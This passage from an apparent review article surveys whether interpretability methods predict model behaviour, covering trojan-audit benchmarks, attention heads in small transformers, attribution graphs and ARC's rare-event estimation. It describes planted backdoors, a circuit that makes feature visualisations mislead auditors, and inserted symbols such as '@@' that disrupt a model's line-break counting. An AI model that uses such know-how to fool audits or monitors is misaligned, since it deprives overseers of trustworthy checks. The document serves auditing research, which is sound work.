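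Feature visualisation had mixed results. Pictures of the output neuron for the wrong label were among the most helpful when the computer represented the image as the output of a small network, but among the least helpful when it built the image from waves, as in *Feature Visualization*. So what people can learn from a picture depends on the drawing method as well as the classifier. Pictures of neurons inside the classifier, which are closer to what Carter and Goh studied, helped less than pictures of the output neuron. Casper and colleagues suggest that several neurons usually represent a trigger together, and that pictures of individual neurons show many irrelevant things.

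A real audit would be harder in some ways. The tools were given the label that the network wrongly assigned, whereas an auditor would not know which of a thousand labels had a fault. Participants also only had to pick the trigger from eight options, not think of it themselves. Networks tend to learn planted faults unusually strongly, which probably makes them easier to find than natural ones.

The researchers also tested sixteen heat-map methods on images that already contained a trigger patch. Most struggled to beat a simple edge detector at locating the patch. Only occlusion, which covers parts of the image in turn and records how the output changes, consistently beat the edge detector.

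A follow-up competition set a new record on the benchmark, but Casper, Yun and colleagues (2024) concluded in *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* that helping people diagnose these faults reliably is still challenging. The third-placed entry, *TextCAVs* (2024), lists words rather than drawing pictures for the concepts that push the classifier towards a label. It led to the discovery of all four faults that the organisers had kept secret. This is encouraging, but four faults are too few to estimate a success rate.

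### How typical were the good examples?

Carter and colleagues acknowledge that they selected the successes they published. They write that not every comparison reveals a useful patch, that some pictures suggest patches that do not work, and that they tested only one network. They worked through three comparisons out of nearly 500,000 possible pairs of ImageNet classes, and do not report how many others they tried. The 40% success rate therefore applies to patches they chose to show, and the rate for all the patches an atlas suggests could be much lower.

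Casper and colleagues found only nine successful attacks of this kind on ImageNet classifiers in earlier work, three of them from the atlas paper. Their automated search found working patches for all nine, usually with features similar to the ones people had identified. They then ran the search on 5,000 pairs of easily confused classes. For all but one pair, it found at least one natural image that caused the intended mistake in at least one photograph. For example, adding cats to a photograph of an envelope could make the classifier label it a carton.

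Mistakes like the baseball one are therefore common between similar classes, and a computer can find them without anyone interpreting a picture. They are much rarer between dissimilar classes. When the researchers tried to make the classifier mistake items of clothing for vehicles and other traffic-related objects, only one of 1,000 natural patches worked on at least half of the photographs. The whale was probably an easy case because it already looked fairly like a shark.

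Feature visualisations help people predict how individual neurons will respond, including neurons that nobody picked for being easy to interpret. In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) showed people such pictures and asked which of two new photographs would strongly excite the same part of the network. Participants were right 82% of the time, against 50% for guessing. They were more accurate, and faster, when they saw natural photographs instead. Photographs that excited the baseball detector might have revealed the same confusion, since ImageNet contains both sharks and baseballs.

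In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) compared the activations that a class's feature visualisation produced in an ordinary network with those that photographs of the same class produced. Through the first two-thirds of the layers, the two differed about as much as activations from photographs of unrelated classes. A feature visualisation can therefore activate the right output even though the network processes it differently from real photographs, which is a reason for more caution in using such pictures to predict mistakes.

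They also proved a limit on what such pictures can guarantee. Suppose you know which images give a neuron its highest and lowest activations, *f*max and *f*min, and what those values are. If you guess the midpoint for any new image, your error will never exceed (*f*max − *f*min)/2. No other method using the same information can guarantee a smaller error for every neural network, because networks that share those two images and values can respond quite differently to other images. This is a worst-case result, so it doesn't conflict with the 82% accuracy on natural photographs.

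Geirhos and colleagues recommend using feature visualisations to suggest hypotheses and other methods to confirm them, which is roughly what happened with the baseball. A developer could also deliberately manipulate the pictures to mislead outside auditors. The researchers gave a classifier a small circuit that distinguished natural photographs from feature visualisations and responded differently to each. The classifier's visualisations could then show anything, including the Mona Lisa, while its accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%.

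## Parentheses models whose rule for new inputs shows in their attention

The predictions about image classifiers each concerned one kind of mistake. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) attempted something more ambitious in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*. They looked inside hundreds of very small transformers as the models handled familiar inputs, and tried to forecast the general rule each would apply to unfamiliar ones. The project grew out of a workshop paper, Kaufmann, Li and colleagues' *Causation Does Not Imply Correlation* (2024). The researchers examined attention patterns, which show how much weight an attention head gives to each earlier position in the text. These patterns were an unpromising place to look. Lee and colleagues rated attention maps as failing on prediction, and researchers have long argued over whether attention explains anything, since a model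 can usually perform just as well with a different pattern.

### Two rules that fit the same data

The models label strings of parentheses True or False. Write *o*(*j*) for the number of opening parentheses among the first *j* symbols and *c*(*j*) for the number of closing ones. The counting rule labels a string of *n* symbols True if

*o*(*n*) = *c*(*n*).

The nesting rule also requires that

*o*(*j*) ≥ *c*(*j*) for every *j* from 1 to *n*,

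so that no parenthesis closes before its partner has opened. The two rules disagree about the string `())(`, which has two parentheses of each kind but goes wrong at the third symbol.

| Position *j* | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symbol | ( | ) | ) | ( |
| *o*(*j*) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| *c*(*j*) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Breaks nesting | no | no | yes | no |

The training data contained no strings like this. Every string labelled True, such as `(())`, satisfied both rules, and every string labelled False, such as `()))`, satisfied neither. A model could therefore label all of the training data correctly with either rule.

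Li and colleagues tested which rule a model had learned by giving it 1,000 new strings with equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses but broken nesting. A model that counts should label them all True, while one that checks nesting should label them all False. The share labelled False can serve as a nesting score, from 0% for pure counting to 100% for pure nesting.

### How 270 models behaved on new strings

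The researchers trained 270 transformers with 53,000 to 153,000 parameters each. They varied the number of layers (one to three), the number of attention heads per layer (two or four) and the strength of weight decay, a penalty that keeps a network's weights small. They trained 15 models for each of the 18 combinations, using five sets of random starting weights and three orderings of the data. All 270 models were at least 99% accurate on familiar strings.

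The models behaved very differently on the new strings. Sixty-six labelled every string True, as the counting rule requires, and 61 of these had only one layer. Another 28, all with two or three layers, had nesting scores of at least 90%, though only three models scored 100%. A third group of 18 used a rule the researchers had not built into the task. They answered True if the first symbol was an opening parenthesis and False if it was a closing one, so they would accept `())(` and reject `))((`. Their nesting score was about 55% because about that share of the new strings began with a closing parenthesis.

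The 18 models could not have been using this first-symbol rule on familiar strings, where it gets half of the False cases wrong. All of them had one layer and were trained without weight decay. Li and colleagues suspect that the rule survives from early in training, and that the models learned to suppress it only on the kind of string they were trained on. Many one-layer models that ended up counting did appear to use the first symbol on new strings for part of their training. If the researchers are right, a mechanism with no visible effect on familiar inputs can determine what a model does with new ones. They identified the 18 models by running models on new strings, which an auditor trying to predict behaviour without testing could not do.

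Li and colleagues conclude that models follow one rule or another, with no continuum between them. The scores support this only loosely. About 130 of the 180 models with more than one layer scored between 10% and 90%, so a model said to follow the nesting rule often only leans towards it.

Some of the variation comes from hyperparameters, the settings that researchers choose before training. All the one-layer models with weight decay learned to count. But under some settings, changing only the starting weights or the order of the data moved the nesting score by more than 90 points. A developer who knew only the settings and the accuracy on familiar strings could not have predicted which rule such a model had learned.

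### Heads that track violations

Each model gives its answer at a marker after the last symbol, so Li and colleagues looked at how the heads distributed attention from that position. They call a symbol a violation if the string up to and including it has more closing than opening parentheses. In `())(`, only the third symbol is a violation.

A head tracks violations on a string if a single threshold on its attention weights separates the violations from the other symbols. On `())(`, weights of 0.1, 0.1, 0.6 and 0.1 would qualify, because only the third symbol, the violation, gets more than, say, 0.5. Weights of 0.3, 0.3, 0.05 and 0.3 would too, because only the violation gets less than 0.3. A head is hierarchical if it tracks violations on at least 80% of the strings that contain both violations and other symbols.

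That standard is hard to meet by chance on longer strings. A head that ranked symbols at random would pass half the time on the four-symbol string `())(`, but only about once in 19,000 attempts on a string of 20 symbols with six violations. The typical string is about 20 symbols long.

A model that counts parentheses needs just the totals at the end of the string. The nesting rule also requires the balance at each position, and a model must have worked out that balance to separate violations from other symbols. A model with a hierarchical head on familiar strings should therefore apply the nesting rule to new ones.

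This also explains why no model had a hierarchical head in its first layer. A first-layer head has access only to each symbol and its position. The second and third symbols of `())(` are both closing parentheses, and only the symbols before them show that the third is a violation and the second is not. A hierarchical head needs an earlier layer to gather that information.

Among the 180 models with two or three layers, 96% of those with a hierarchical head on familiar strings had a nesting score above 50%, and 68% of the models that scored above 50% had such a head. Finding a head is therefore strong evidence that a model leans towards nesting, but not finding one is much weaker evidence against nesting. A transformer can also check nesting with nearly uniform attention, which leaves no pattern to find.

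The 96% would be less impressive if the heads only reflected the training settings. All the two-layer models with the strongest weight decay leaned towards nesting, for example, which could have been predicted from the settings alone. Li and colleagues therefore compared models with the same number of layers and the same weight decay. In every such group with nesting scores both above and below 50%, the typical model without a hierarchical head scored no higher than the bottom quarter of the models with one. The attention patterns thus provided information that the training settings did not.

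### A second test with English questions

The researchers repeated the exercise with 79 language models that turn statements into questions. These models had six layers and about 19 million parameters, and differed essentially only in their random seeds. Given "My dog does like the ravens that do dance", a model should produce "Does my dog like the ravens that do dance?" It could do this by moving either the first auxiliary verb or the main clause's auxiliary to the front. These were always the same word in the training sentences, but they differ in "My dog who doesn't sing does dance", where the first rule produces a question starting with "Doesn't" and the second, one starting with "Does".

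This time the sign was an attention head in the first three layers. To count, the head had to give more than 20% of its attention to the main auxiliary just before the model wrote its question, in at least 80% of familiar sentences. Of the 79 models, 59 had such a head, and 76% of those 59 mostly used the main-clause rule on new sentences. Of all the models that mostly used that rule, 85% had such a head.

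These figures represent a much smaller improvement over guessing than the parentheses result does, although the two sound similar. They imply that 53 of the 79 models mostly used the main-clause rule, so always predicting that rule would be right 67% of the time. Predicting from the heads would be right for 57 models, or 72%, which is only four more. The association is probably real, since only 8 of the 20 models without such a head used the main-clause rule.

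The interpretation is also weaker. In familiar sentences the main auxiliary is always the first auxiliary, so a head that attends to one attends to the other. Calling it a detector of main auxiliaries is a guess, like saying whether the neuron in Lee and colleagues' translation example detects doctors or men. The parentheses heads don't have this problem, because on familiar strings they already make a distinction that isn't needed for counting.

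### Removing the attention patterns

If the hierarchical heads carry out the nesting rule, disrupting them should make a model follow that rule less often. Li and colleagues tested this by forcing every head in a model to spread its attention evenly over all earlier positions. The result depended on the model's type of head.

Violation-detecting heads always give more weight to violations. Sign-matching heads do so only if the last symbol is a violation, and otherwise favour non-violations. Every new string has equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses, so its last symbol is never a violation. On `())(`, a violation-detecting head attends mostly to the third symbol, whereas a sign-matching head attends mostly to the other three.

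When the researchers flattened the attention of models that had violation-detecting heads on the new strings, nesting scores fell, as expected. Scores rose when they did the same to models that had sign-matching heads on the new strings. Both kinds of head were associated with nesting, but the sign-matching heads were reducing it. The trend was the same but weaker when the researchers flattened one head at a time.

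This could happen because a sign-matching head must distinguish violations from other symbols, so its presence shows that the model has computed what the nesting rule requires. But on `())(`, the head gives the least weight to the one symbol that proves the string is badly nested. Spreading the attention evenly restores some of that weight. Li and colleagues suggest that these heads are either a by-product of learning the nesting rule or a mechanism that malfunctions on new strings. They doubt that the heads are left over from early training, because weight decay makes such heads more common but seems to remove the first-symbol rule.

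The paradox is narrower than it first appears, because the heads were classified differently for the forecast and the reversal. For the forecast, the researchers classified heads by what they did on familiar strings. When they grouped models by those heads, flattening attention tended to lower nesting scores for both types. The rise appeared only when they classified heads by what they did on the new strings. The two classifications differ because some heads change their behaviour, and a quarter of those that were sign-matching on familiar strings switched to favouring violations on new ones. So the heads used for the forecast don't generally suppress the rule they predict, although some do, and nobody could identify those from familiar strings alone.

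Intervening on the heads with familiar strings would not have helped much either. Flattening all attention lowered accuracy on these strings by only 0.5% on average, and the size of the effect was only weakly correlated with its size on new strings (0.24). A researcher who ran only this test might have dismissed the heads as unimportant. Li and colleagues suggest that the models have backup mechanisms that work on familiar strings but become unreliable on new ones.

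In the question models, disabling the heads made almost no difference. Scores on new sentences changed by +0.2 percentage points with one method (95% interval −0.4 to +0.9) and by −0.7 with another (−2.0 to +0.4). These figures don't support the claim in the paper's introduction that the result confirms the heads implement the rule. They fit better with heads that indicate the rule but neither help nor hinder the model in applying it, although backup mechanisms could be hiding an effect.

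This matters for correcting models as well as predicting them. Suppose a developer wanted models that nest properly and strengthened sign-matching heads because good models tended to have them. The change would probably make the models worse on strings like `())(`.

### Is a correlation enough?

Li and colleagues defend their approach by appealing to instrumentalism, the view in philosophy of science that a theory should be judged by how well it predicts, whether or not its parts correspond to real causes. They want to know which rule a model follows, and an attention head can be good evidence of the rule without helping to carry it out. They point out that geneticists routinely rely on correlations across populations because an engineered change can disrupt unrelated processes. One medical study they cite found that redheads are more sensitive to heat pain and get less relief from a common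 local anaesthetic. An anaesthetist can use that information even though dyeing a patient's hair would not change how the patient responds.

They also argue that causal experiments are less decisive than people assume. Several explanations often fit the same intervention, and the one that survives may fail on new data. In their own ablations, for example, the same intervention had little effect on familiar strings and a large effect on new ones.

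Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) take the opposite side in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*. They use computer scientist Judea Pearl's ladder of questions. The lowest rung asks whether two things occur together, the next asks whether changing one changes the other, and the highest asks what would have happened in a particular case if something had been different. Evidence from one rung does not justify a claim on a higher one. For example, an activation may predict a refusal only because an earlier part of the model's computation influences both.

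Li and colleagues could accept all of this, since they do not claim that the heads cause nesting. The objection is more damaging when it concerns transfer, because researchers who don't know why a sign and a behaviour go together can't say when the sign will stop predicting the behaviour. With redheads there is at least a large and varied population to check. Li and colleagues checked their sign on models that had the same design and learned from the same data, and they acknowledge that this may not be possible with real models. Companies do not train 270 copies of their largest model to see which attention patterns go with which behaviour. Individual heads may also matter less in a large model, and the researchers knew in advance which two rules to look for.

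One way around this is to learn the sign on small models and apply it to larger ones. *Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers* (Chou, Kirsanov and colleagues, 2026) did this with image classifiers. The researchers trained many small networks and found that those that packed the activations for each class into unusually few dimensions did worse when their features were reused to recognise new classes. They then took 20 publicly available designs, each released with an older and a newer set of weights, and used two measures of this kind to predict which set would do better on nine other image collections. The predictions were right in 92 of 126 comparisons (73%). Choosing the set with the higher accuracy on familiar images, as developers usually do, was right only 37% of the time.

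That result is useful, but it includes fewer independent successes than it appears to. The measures favoured the older weights in 13 of the 14 designs behind those comparisons, and always choosing the older weights would have been right in 85 of the 126 comparisons, or 67%. In effect, the measures made one good prediction, that the newer weights would transfer less well, and correctly identified one exception. The sign also failed to carry over to another kind of unfamiliar input. When Chou and colleagues tested their small networks on blurred or noisy versions of familiar images, ordinary accuracy was the better predictor, which a user could not have foreseen from the original correlation.

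Another approach looks for signs closer to the computation. Banerjee, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2026), in *Can Circuit Alignment Predict OOD Generalization?*, argue that two networks can compute nearly identical activations along different paths, so measures based on activations alone can miss the difference. They scored 48 image models by whether each class kept the same circuit across visual styles and whether different classes used different circuits. The ranking by this score had a correlation of 0.88 with the ranking by accuracy on a new style, compared with 0.58 for the best of three measures based on activations. They also prove that the method recovers the true ranking as the number of sampled styles grows, but the proof assumes that models with better circuit scores are more accurate on new styles. This is the claim in question, and the evidence for it is again a correlation across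 a population of models.

Causal evidence has done better at a different task, predicting whether a language model's individual answers will be correct. In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) did this for tasks that included retrieving facts and following instructions. One of their methods checks whether the model has correctly computed the intermediate quantities that its solution depends on. Another measures how close an activation is to the boundary between two values of such a quantity. On unfamiliar inputs, the most reliable predictors were features with a distinctive causal role in the model's behaviour.

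This is consistent with the parentheses result because the two studies make different comparisons. Li and colleagues predict which of many models will follow a rule, and a by-product of learning the rule can be enough for that. Huang and colleagues predict which of one model's answers will be right. A by-product that is present on every input can't distinguish right answers from wrong ones, but a quantity that the answer depends on can. A company with a single large model is closer to the second situation. It can also work out how one mechanism operates and then look for inputs that would make it fail, as researchers did when they caused a language model to make mistakes about where to break a line of text.

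## Language model circuits that revealed a weakness in advance

Researchers need to understand a mechanism in some detail to find an input that will make it fail. For language models, one of the main ways to do this is to draw an attribution graph, a diagram of the features that led a model to its next word on a particular prompt. In two studies from late 2025, researchers traced mechanisms closely enough to write text that a model would mishandle. One study examined how a commercial model decides where to break a line, and the other a small model that OpenAI had trained to be easy to interpret.

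### From a prompt to a graph

Each layer of a transformer has attention heads and a block of neurons called an MLP (multi-layer perceptron), which processes the information at each position. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) makes the MLPs readable by training a substitute called a transcoder. A transcoder is trained to predict an MLP's output from its input using only a few features at a time, whereas a sparse autoencoder reconstructs the same activation it is given.

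In a cross-layer transcoder, a feature reads from one layer and can contribute to the output of that layer and all later ones. Write *a*ⱼ for the strengths of the features that read from layer *j*. The estimated output of the MLP at layer *k* is then

*ŷ*ₖ = *D*₁ₖ*a*₁ + *D*₂ₖ*a*₂ + … + *D*ₖₖ*a*ₖ,

where each column of *D*ⱼₖ is what one feature from layer *j* adds at layer *k*. Training penalises both the gap between *ŷ*ₖ and the real output and the use of many features at once. The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight model that Anthropic released in October 2024, had 30 million features.

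The researchers build a replacement model by substituting the transcoder for the original model's MLPs. To study one prompt, they add back the transcoder's error at each layer, as "error nodes" that nobody can interpret, and copy the attention patterns from the original model. The corrections guarantee that the replacement gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt, so the match isn't evidence that the two models work in the same way.

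With attention fixed, one feature's direct effect on another is its strength multiplied by the weight between them. If a "Dallas" feature has a strength of 5 and the weight from it to a "Texas" feature is 0.4, it contributes 2 to "Texas". These contributions add up to each feature's total input, so researchers can work backwards from the answer to the words in the prompt. Even a short prompt can produce millions of connections, so an algorithm removes the features that have little influence on the answer. This typically leaves a tenth of the features and loses about a fifth of the explained behaviour. People then label the remaining features and group similar ones by hand.

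The graph describes the replacement model, so the last step is to change the features in the original model and check whether its output changes as the graph implies. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) did this in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* with the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". Their graph shows a path from "Dallas" through "Texas" to "Austin" and a direct connection from "Dallas" to "Austin", so the model appears to combine two-step reasoning with a memorised shortcut.

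When the researchers suppressed the "Dallas" features, the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed a group of features that lead it to name a capital, it gave words that were not capitals. They then replaced the "Texas" features with "California" features from a similar prompt about Oakland, and the model answered "Sacramento". They had labelled and grouped the features before measuring any of these effects.

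Graphs are less reliable for predicting exact answers. Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 using one set of features to find the last digit and another to estimate the total. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the features for the 6, the model answered 98 instead of 95, as if it had added 9 and 9 to get the last digit. By the same reasoning, suppressing the features for the 9 should have given 92, because 6 and 6 make 12, but the model answered 91.

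All of these experiments predict what happens when someone edits the model. An auditor usually needs to predict what the unedited model will do with new text, which is a harder test of the explanation.

### Where to break a line

Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) ran a test of this kind in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, which studies how Claude 3.5 Haiku continues text with a fixed line width, as in old emails and source code. People can see when a line is nearly full, but a language model receives text as tokens, which are numbers that represent words or parts of words and don't show how many characters they contain. The model has to infer the line width from earlier lines, count the characters in the current one, and compare the space left with the length of the next word.

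In the study's main example, lines have at most 50 characters and the current line has 42. The next word, "aluminum", needs ten characters including its space and full stop, so it doesn't fit. The model gives a probability of 0.79 to starting a new line.

The researchers found ten features for the character count, each active over a range. One is active from about 35 to 55 characters, for example, and another from about 45 to 65. The model's average activations for counts from 1 to 150 form a twisting curve that lies almost entirely within six dimensions. A straight line would have to be very long to keep 150 counts distinguishable, whereas a curve can separate neighbouring counts without such large numbers. To check that the model uses this curve, they edited the activation *h* at the end of the "aluminum" prompt:

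*h*′ = *h* − *μ*₄₂ + *μ*꜀,

where *μ*꜀ is the average activation for a count of *c*. Changing *c* changed whether the model broke the line.

The model stores the line width on a similar curve. Attention heads that the researchers call boundary heads rotate one curve relative to the other, so that each character count lines up with a slightly larger width. An attention head gives the most weight to positions that best match its query, so a boundary head attends strongly to the previous line break when the current line is nearly full. One of these heads gives similar outputs whether 5 or 17 characters remain. After finding the first boundary head, the researchers correctly predicted that the model would need others.

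Later layers combine the remaining space with the length of the next word. The model represents these two quantities in nearly perpendicular directions, so a flat boundary can separate words that fit on the line from words that don't. On real text, this boundary scored 0.91 at identifying which places needed a line break (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect).

The weakness is in how the model counts characters. Attention heads in the first layer start from the previous line break. In effect, they multiply the number of tokens since then by an average length of about four characters, then adjust for long or short words. If these heads attended to something else, the count could be wrong.

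To find out what might attract the heads' attention, the researchers looked at how the heads behave in other kinds of text. In a git diff, a file that records changes to code, some heads that normally attend to the previous line break attend to the symbols `@@` instead. This makes sense in a diff, because the text whose length matters may not begin at the line break. But if the heads also attended to `@@` in ordinary prose, they would miscount.

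The researchers inserted `@@` into the "aluminum" prompt without changing the length of the lines. The heads divided their attention between the line break and the new symbols, and the insertion disrupted the model's prediction of a line break. A similar insertion misled the model when the researchers asked it to compare the lengths of two pieces of text, whichever order the options came in. The model seemed to measure from the `@@` onwards. If the text after the `@@` was longer than the alternative, the model chose the alternative as the shorter one.

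Gurnee and colleagues then inserted 180 pairs of characters at the same two places. Most lowered the probability of a line break only moderately, and a line break usually remained the most likely continuation. A few lowered it much more, and most of these were symbols used in code, such as `>>`, `}}` and `||`. Pairs that diverted more of the counting heads' attention also tended to lower the probability more.

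The paper lists seven especially disruptive pairs, including `@@`. If the 180 pairs are typical, a random guess would have had about a 4% chance of finding one, so studying the heads helped. But a search through pairs would also have found `@@`, and it did find others that the researchers had not predicted. They report the main effect for a single passage and give no failure rate across many passages. Their account of the mechanism shows that this kind of mistake is possible and why it happens, but not how often it would occur in normal use.

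A standard attribution graph would not have revealed this weakness, because it takes attention patterns as given and doesn't explain why a head attends where it does. When a model completes a repeated name such as "Aunt Sally", the graph shows that the earlier "Sally" led to the second one, but not why a head attended to the earlier one. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) extended the graphs to explain attention in terms of pairs of features. The line-breaking study used this extension to find the boundary heads.

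In *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs*, Sinii and Balagansky (2026) looked for the same kind of counting in models with public weights, including Llama 3.1, Gemma 2 and Qwen3. They found that size alone does not determine how well a model places line breaks, so an auditor can't assume that a larger model will have the same mechanism or weakness.

### How far to trust a replacement model

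The replacement model is a rough copy of the original without the corrections for a particular prompt. Ameisen and colleagues tested their largest transcoder for an 18-layer research model on text where the original model predicted the next token correctly but with less than 80% confidence. The replacement model predicted the same token only half the time.

The corrections hide this gap without explaining it. In one representative graph, features supplied 80% of the input to the parts that mattered, and error nodes supplied the rest. But only 61% of the influence on the answer could be traced back to the words in the prompt, because a single error node can interrupt a long chain of features.

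A useful test of how well the graph predicts an edit's effects is to compare the influence it shows with what happens when someone removes a feature from the original model. The rank correlation between the two was 0.72 for pairs of features. Predictions were reasonably good one layer after a change, but errors grew over later layers. The researchers also typically tried edits over several ranges of layers and reported the range with the largest effect, which makes the graphs look somewhat more accurate than if the range had to be chosen in advance.

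A replacement model can also reach the right answer by a different route from the original model. Ameisen and colleagues built two graphs for a prompt that asks for Copenhagen's country. When each layer had its own transcoder, "Copenhagen" and "Denmark" features reinforced each other over several layers. The cross-layer version compressed this into a much shorter path, which is easier to read but would be misleading if the original model uses the longer one.

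In *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue that a graph is first of all an explanation of the substitute. Researchers who judge a substitute only by whether its outputs match the original's cannot distinguish two mechanisms that produce the same outputs. The Dallas experiment reduces this problem because the original model answered "Sacramento", and a poor substitute would probably have predicted effects that did not appear. Some of the problem remains because the researchers used the transcoder's features to choose their edits.

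Lindsey and colleagues say their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Their published examples come from these successes, and even those graphs captured only a small fraction of what the model was doing. Unusual prompts can be especially difficult. When Ameisen and colleagues traced a model's refusal of a malware request written in scrambled letters, almost everything on the scrambled words was an error node, and they could not tell what had triggered the refusal. An auditor would particularly want to predict behaviour on inputs like this, because ordinary tests are less likely to cover them.

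For the same reason, Lindsey and colleagues warn that finding nothing wrong should be only slightly reassuring. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a dangerous mechanism, and the method would find it a quarter of the time. A clean result would lower the estimate only to about 8%.

### A model built to be read

Researchers can avoid the replacement problem by making the model itself easier to read. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers on Python code. After each training step, they set most of the weights to zero, keeping only the largest in each part of the network. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand was nonzero, so each neuron had few connections to trace.

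They gave the models 20 simple tasks with two possible answers, such as whether to close a string with a single or double quotation mark. For each task, an algorithm searched for the circuit, the smallest set of parts that could still do the task with every other part fixed at its average activation. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary dense models that predicted text equally well. Removing a circuit's parts from the full model severely damaged its performance on the task, so the circuit was necessary for the task as well as sufficient.

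One task was to decide whether a Python list should end with `]` or `]]`, depending on whether it was a simple list or a list inside another. The model detects opening brackets, and an attention head averages this signal over all the text so far. A head in a later layer favours `]]` if the average is high enough. In simplified form, the signal is

average = *b*/*n*,

where *b* is the number of opening brackets and *n* the number of tokens. This is a poor way to count, because the average falls as the text gets longer even if the number of brackets stays the same. The invented figures below show what would happen if the model chose `]]` for any average above 0.07.

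| Text so far | Opening brackets | Tokens | Average | Model's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short simple list | 1 | 20 | 0.05 | `]` (right) |
| Short nested list | 2 | 20 | 0.10 | `]]` (right) |
| Long nested list | 2 | 80 | 0.025 | `]` (wrong) |
| Simple list after a comment with two stray brackets | 3 | 30 | 0.10 | `]]` (wrong) |

Gao and colleagues confirmed both kinds of mistake in the full model. The model closed long nested lists with a single bracket, and unmatched brackets in a code comment made it close a simple list with two. They plot the failures on long lists without stating a rate, but they report that these failures closely followed the strength of the averaged signal.

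The circuit's averaging rule predicts two opposite errors: too few brackets when the text is long, and too many when there are stray brackets. This is stronger evidence for the circuit than trouble with long lists alone, which someone could guess of a small model without looking inside. Dense models of similar ability also struggled with long lists. The researchers did not trace those models' circuits, so the models may use the same kind of average or fail for a different reason.

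The published diagram of the circuit has only 7 parts and 4 connections. To make it that small, the researchers removed redundant parts by hand, including a second attention head that did almost the same job. Another 283 connections link the circuit's channels to the rest of the model, and parts left out of the diagram have a further 1,217. The researchers doubt that anyone could have traced the circuit without already knowing the task. This matters for auditing because auditors may need to find behaviour that nobody has thought to look for.

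Weight-sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as dense models of similar ability. Gao and colleagues do not expect them to match the most capable models, and have had difficulty keeping them readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. As an alternative, they trained a sparse model alongside an existing dense one, with "bridges" that translate activations between the two. They changed the sparse model's record of which quotation mark had opened a string and carried this edit over to the dense model, which became much more likely to close the string with the other mark. A similar edit on another task had a weaker effect.

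### Labour and automation

This work takes a lot of human time. Lindsey and colleagues say that an experienced person can sometimes spot the main mechanism in a graph within ten minutes and usually understands the overall picture in one to two hours, though checking it takes longer. Anthropic similarly estimates a few hours per circuit, even for prompts of only tens of words. Gao and colleagues spent about a day of a researcher's time on each of three circuits, chosen because they looked simple.

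The line-breaking study says its approach took a lot of researcher time, but gives no total. The researchers first tried to understand the mechanism with probes and interventions, without sparse features, and made little progress because they didn't know which quantities to look for. Even after they found the relevant features, they couldn't distinguish many of them by looking at ordinary examples, so they had to create text with controlled line widths to work out what each feature did.

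Attribution graphs take so much work that they are easier to use for checking a particular suspicion than for searching a whole model. Researchers have used them, for example, to confirm an audit finding from natural language autoencoders, which turn activations into text. Better software has reduced the work of drawing the graphs, but people still have to interpret them. Anthropic released its tools in May 2025, and Neuronpedia, a website for exploring model features, reports that several groups have since built their own versions for open models.

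*Automated Circuit Interpretation via Probe Prompting* aims to automate that step too. Its evidence comes from short factual prompts run on Gemma-2-2B, a small open model. The method does not yet explain attention, so it could not find a weakness like the one in the line-breaking heads.

*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (July 2026) tries to explain a model one weight at a time. It tested an automated pipeline on models including a weight-sparse coding model from OpenAI's study, and found that a substantial fraction of the non-zero weights had interpretable roles of their own, which was not true of dense models. If the approach works for whole circuits, researchers might notice a rule like the bracket average without first choosing a task that depends on it.

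## Estimating a network's outputs without running it

Tracing a circuit can show that a model will make a particular mistake, but the studies of line breaks and brackets did not report how often the mistake would occur in normal use. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit research group, wants to calculate such rates from a network's weights, without running the network on any inputs. So far, ARC can do this well only for networks with random weights.

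### Rare disasters

If a model does something catastrophic on one input in a billion, someone testing it on random inputs would need about a billion runs to see it once, and about a hundred billion to measure the rate to within 10%.

Knowing how the model works could greatly reduce the computation needed for the estimate. The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* gives an example in which an output counts as catastrophic only if it meets three conditions. Suppose each condition holds for one input in a million, and an analysis of the model shows that the three are independent. The probability that all three hold is then 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻¹⁸. Researchers can measure each condition separately with a few million samples, instead of the 10¹⁸ they would need to see the catastrophe. But if the analysis is wrong and the three conditions always occur together, the true probability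 is one in a million, a trillion times higher than the estimate.

ARC wants developers to use such estimates in training. They would build a detector for catastrophic outputs, estimate how often the model triggers it, and adjust the weights to lower the estimate.

### The matching sampling principle

ARC's research rests on a conjecture, the matching sampling principle, that analysing a network's structure can always do at least as well as sampling. Write *M*(*c*, *x*) for the output of a network with weights *θ*, where *x* is a random input and *c* is a second random input, called the context, that stays fixed during each estimate. An estimator *G* receives *θ*, *c*, a tolerance *ε* and an explanation *π* of the network's structure, which can be about as long as *θ* itself. The principle holds that every architecture has an estimator, and every choice of weights has an explanation, such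 that for every *ε*

E꜀[(*G*(*θ*, *π*, *c*, *ε*) − Eₓ[*M*(*c*, *x*)])²] ≤ *ε*² E꜀[Varₓ *M*(*c*, *x*)],

where E꜀ and Eₓ are averages over *c* and *x*. The estimator's running time must also be at most a constant multiple of the time it takes to run the network 1/*ε*² times. The right-hand side is the squared error of an average over 1/*ε*² random samples. With *ε* = 0.01, for example, the estimator has roughly the time of 10,000 runs and must be at least as accurate as 10,000 samples. The context closes a loophole, because without it the explanation could simply state the answer.

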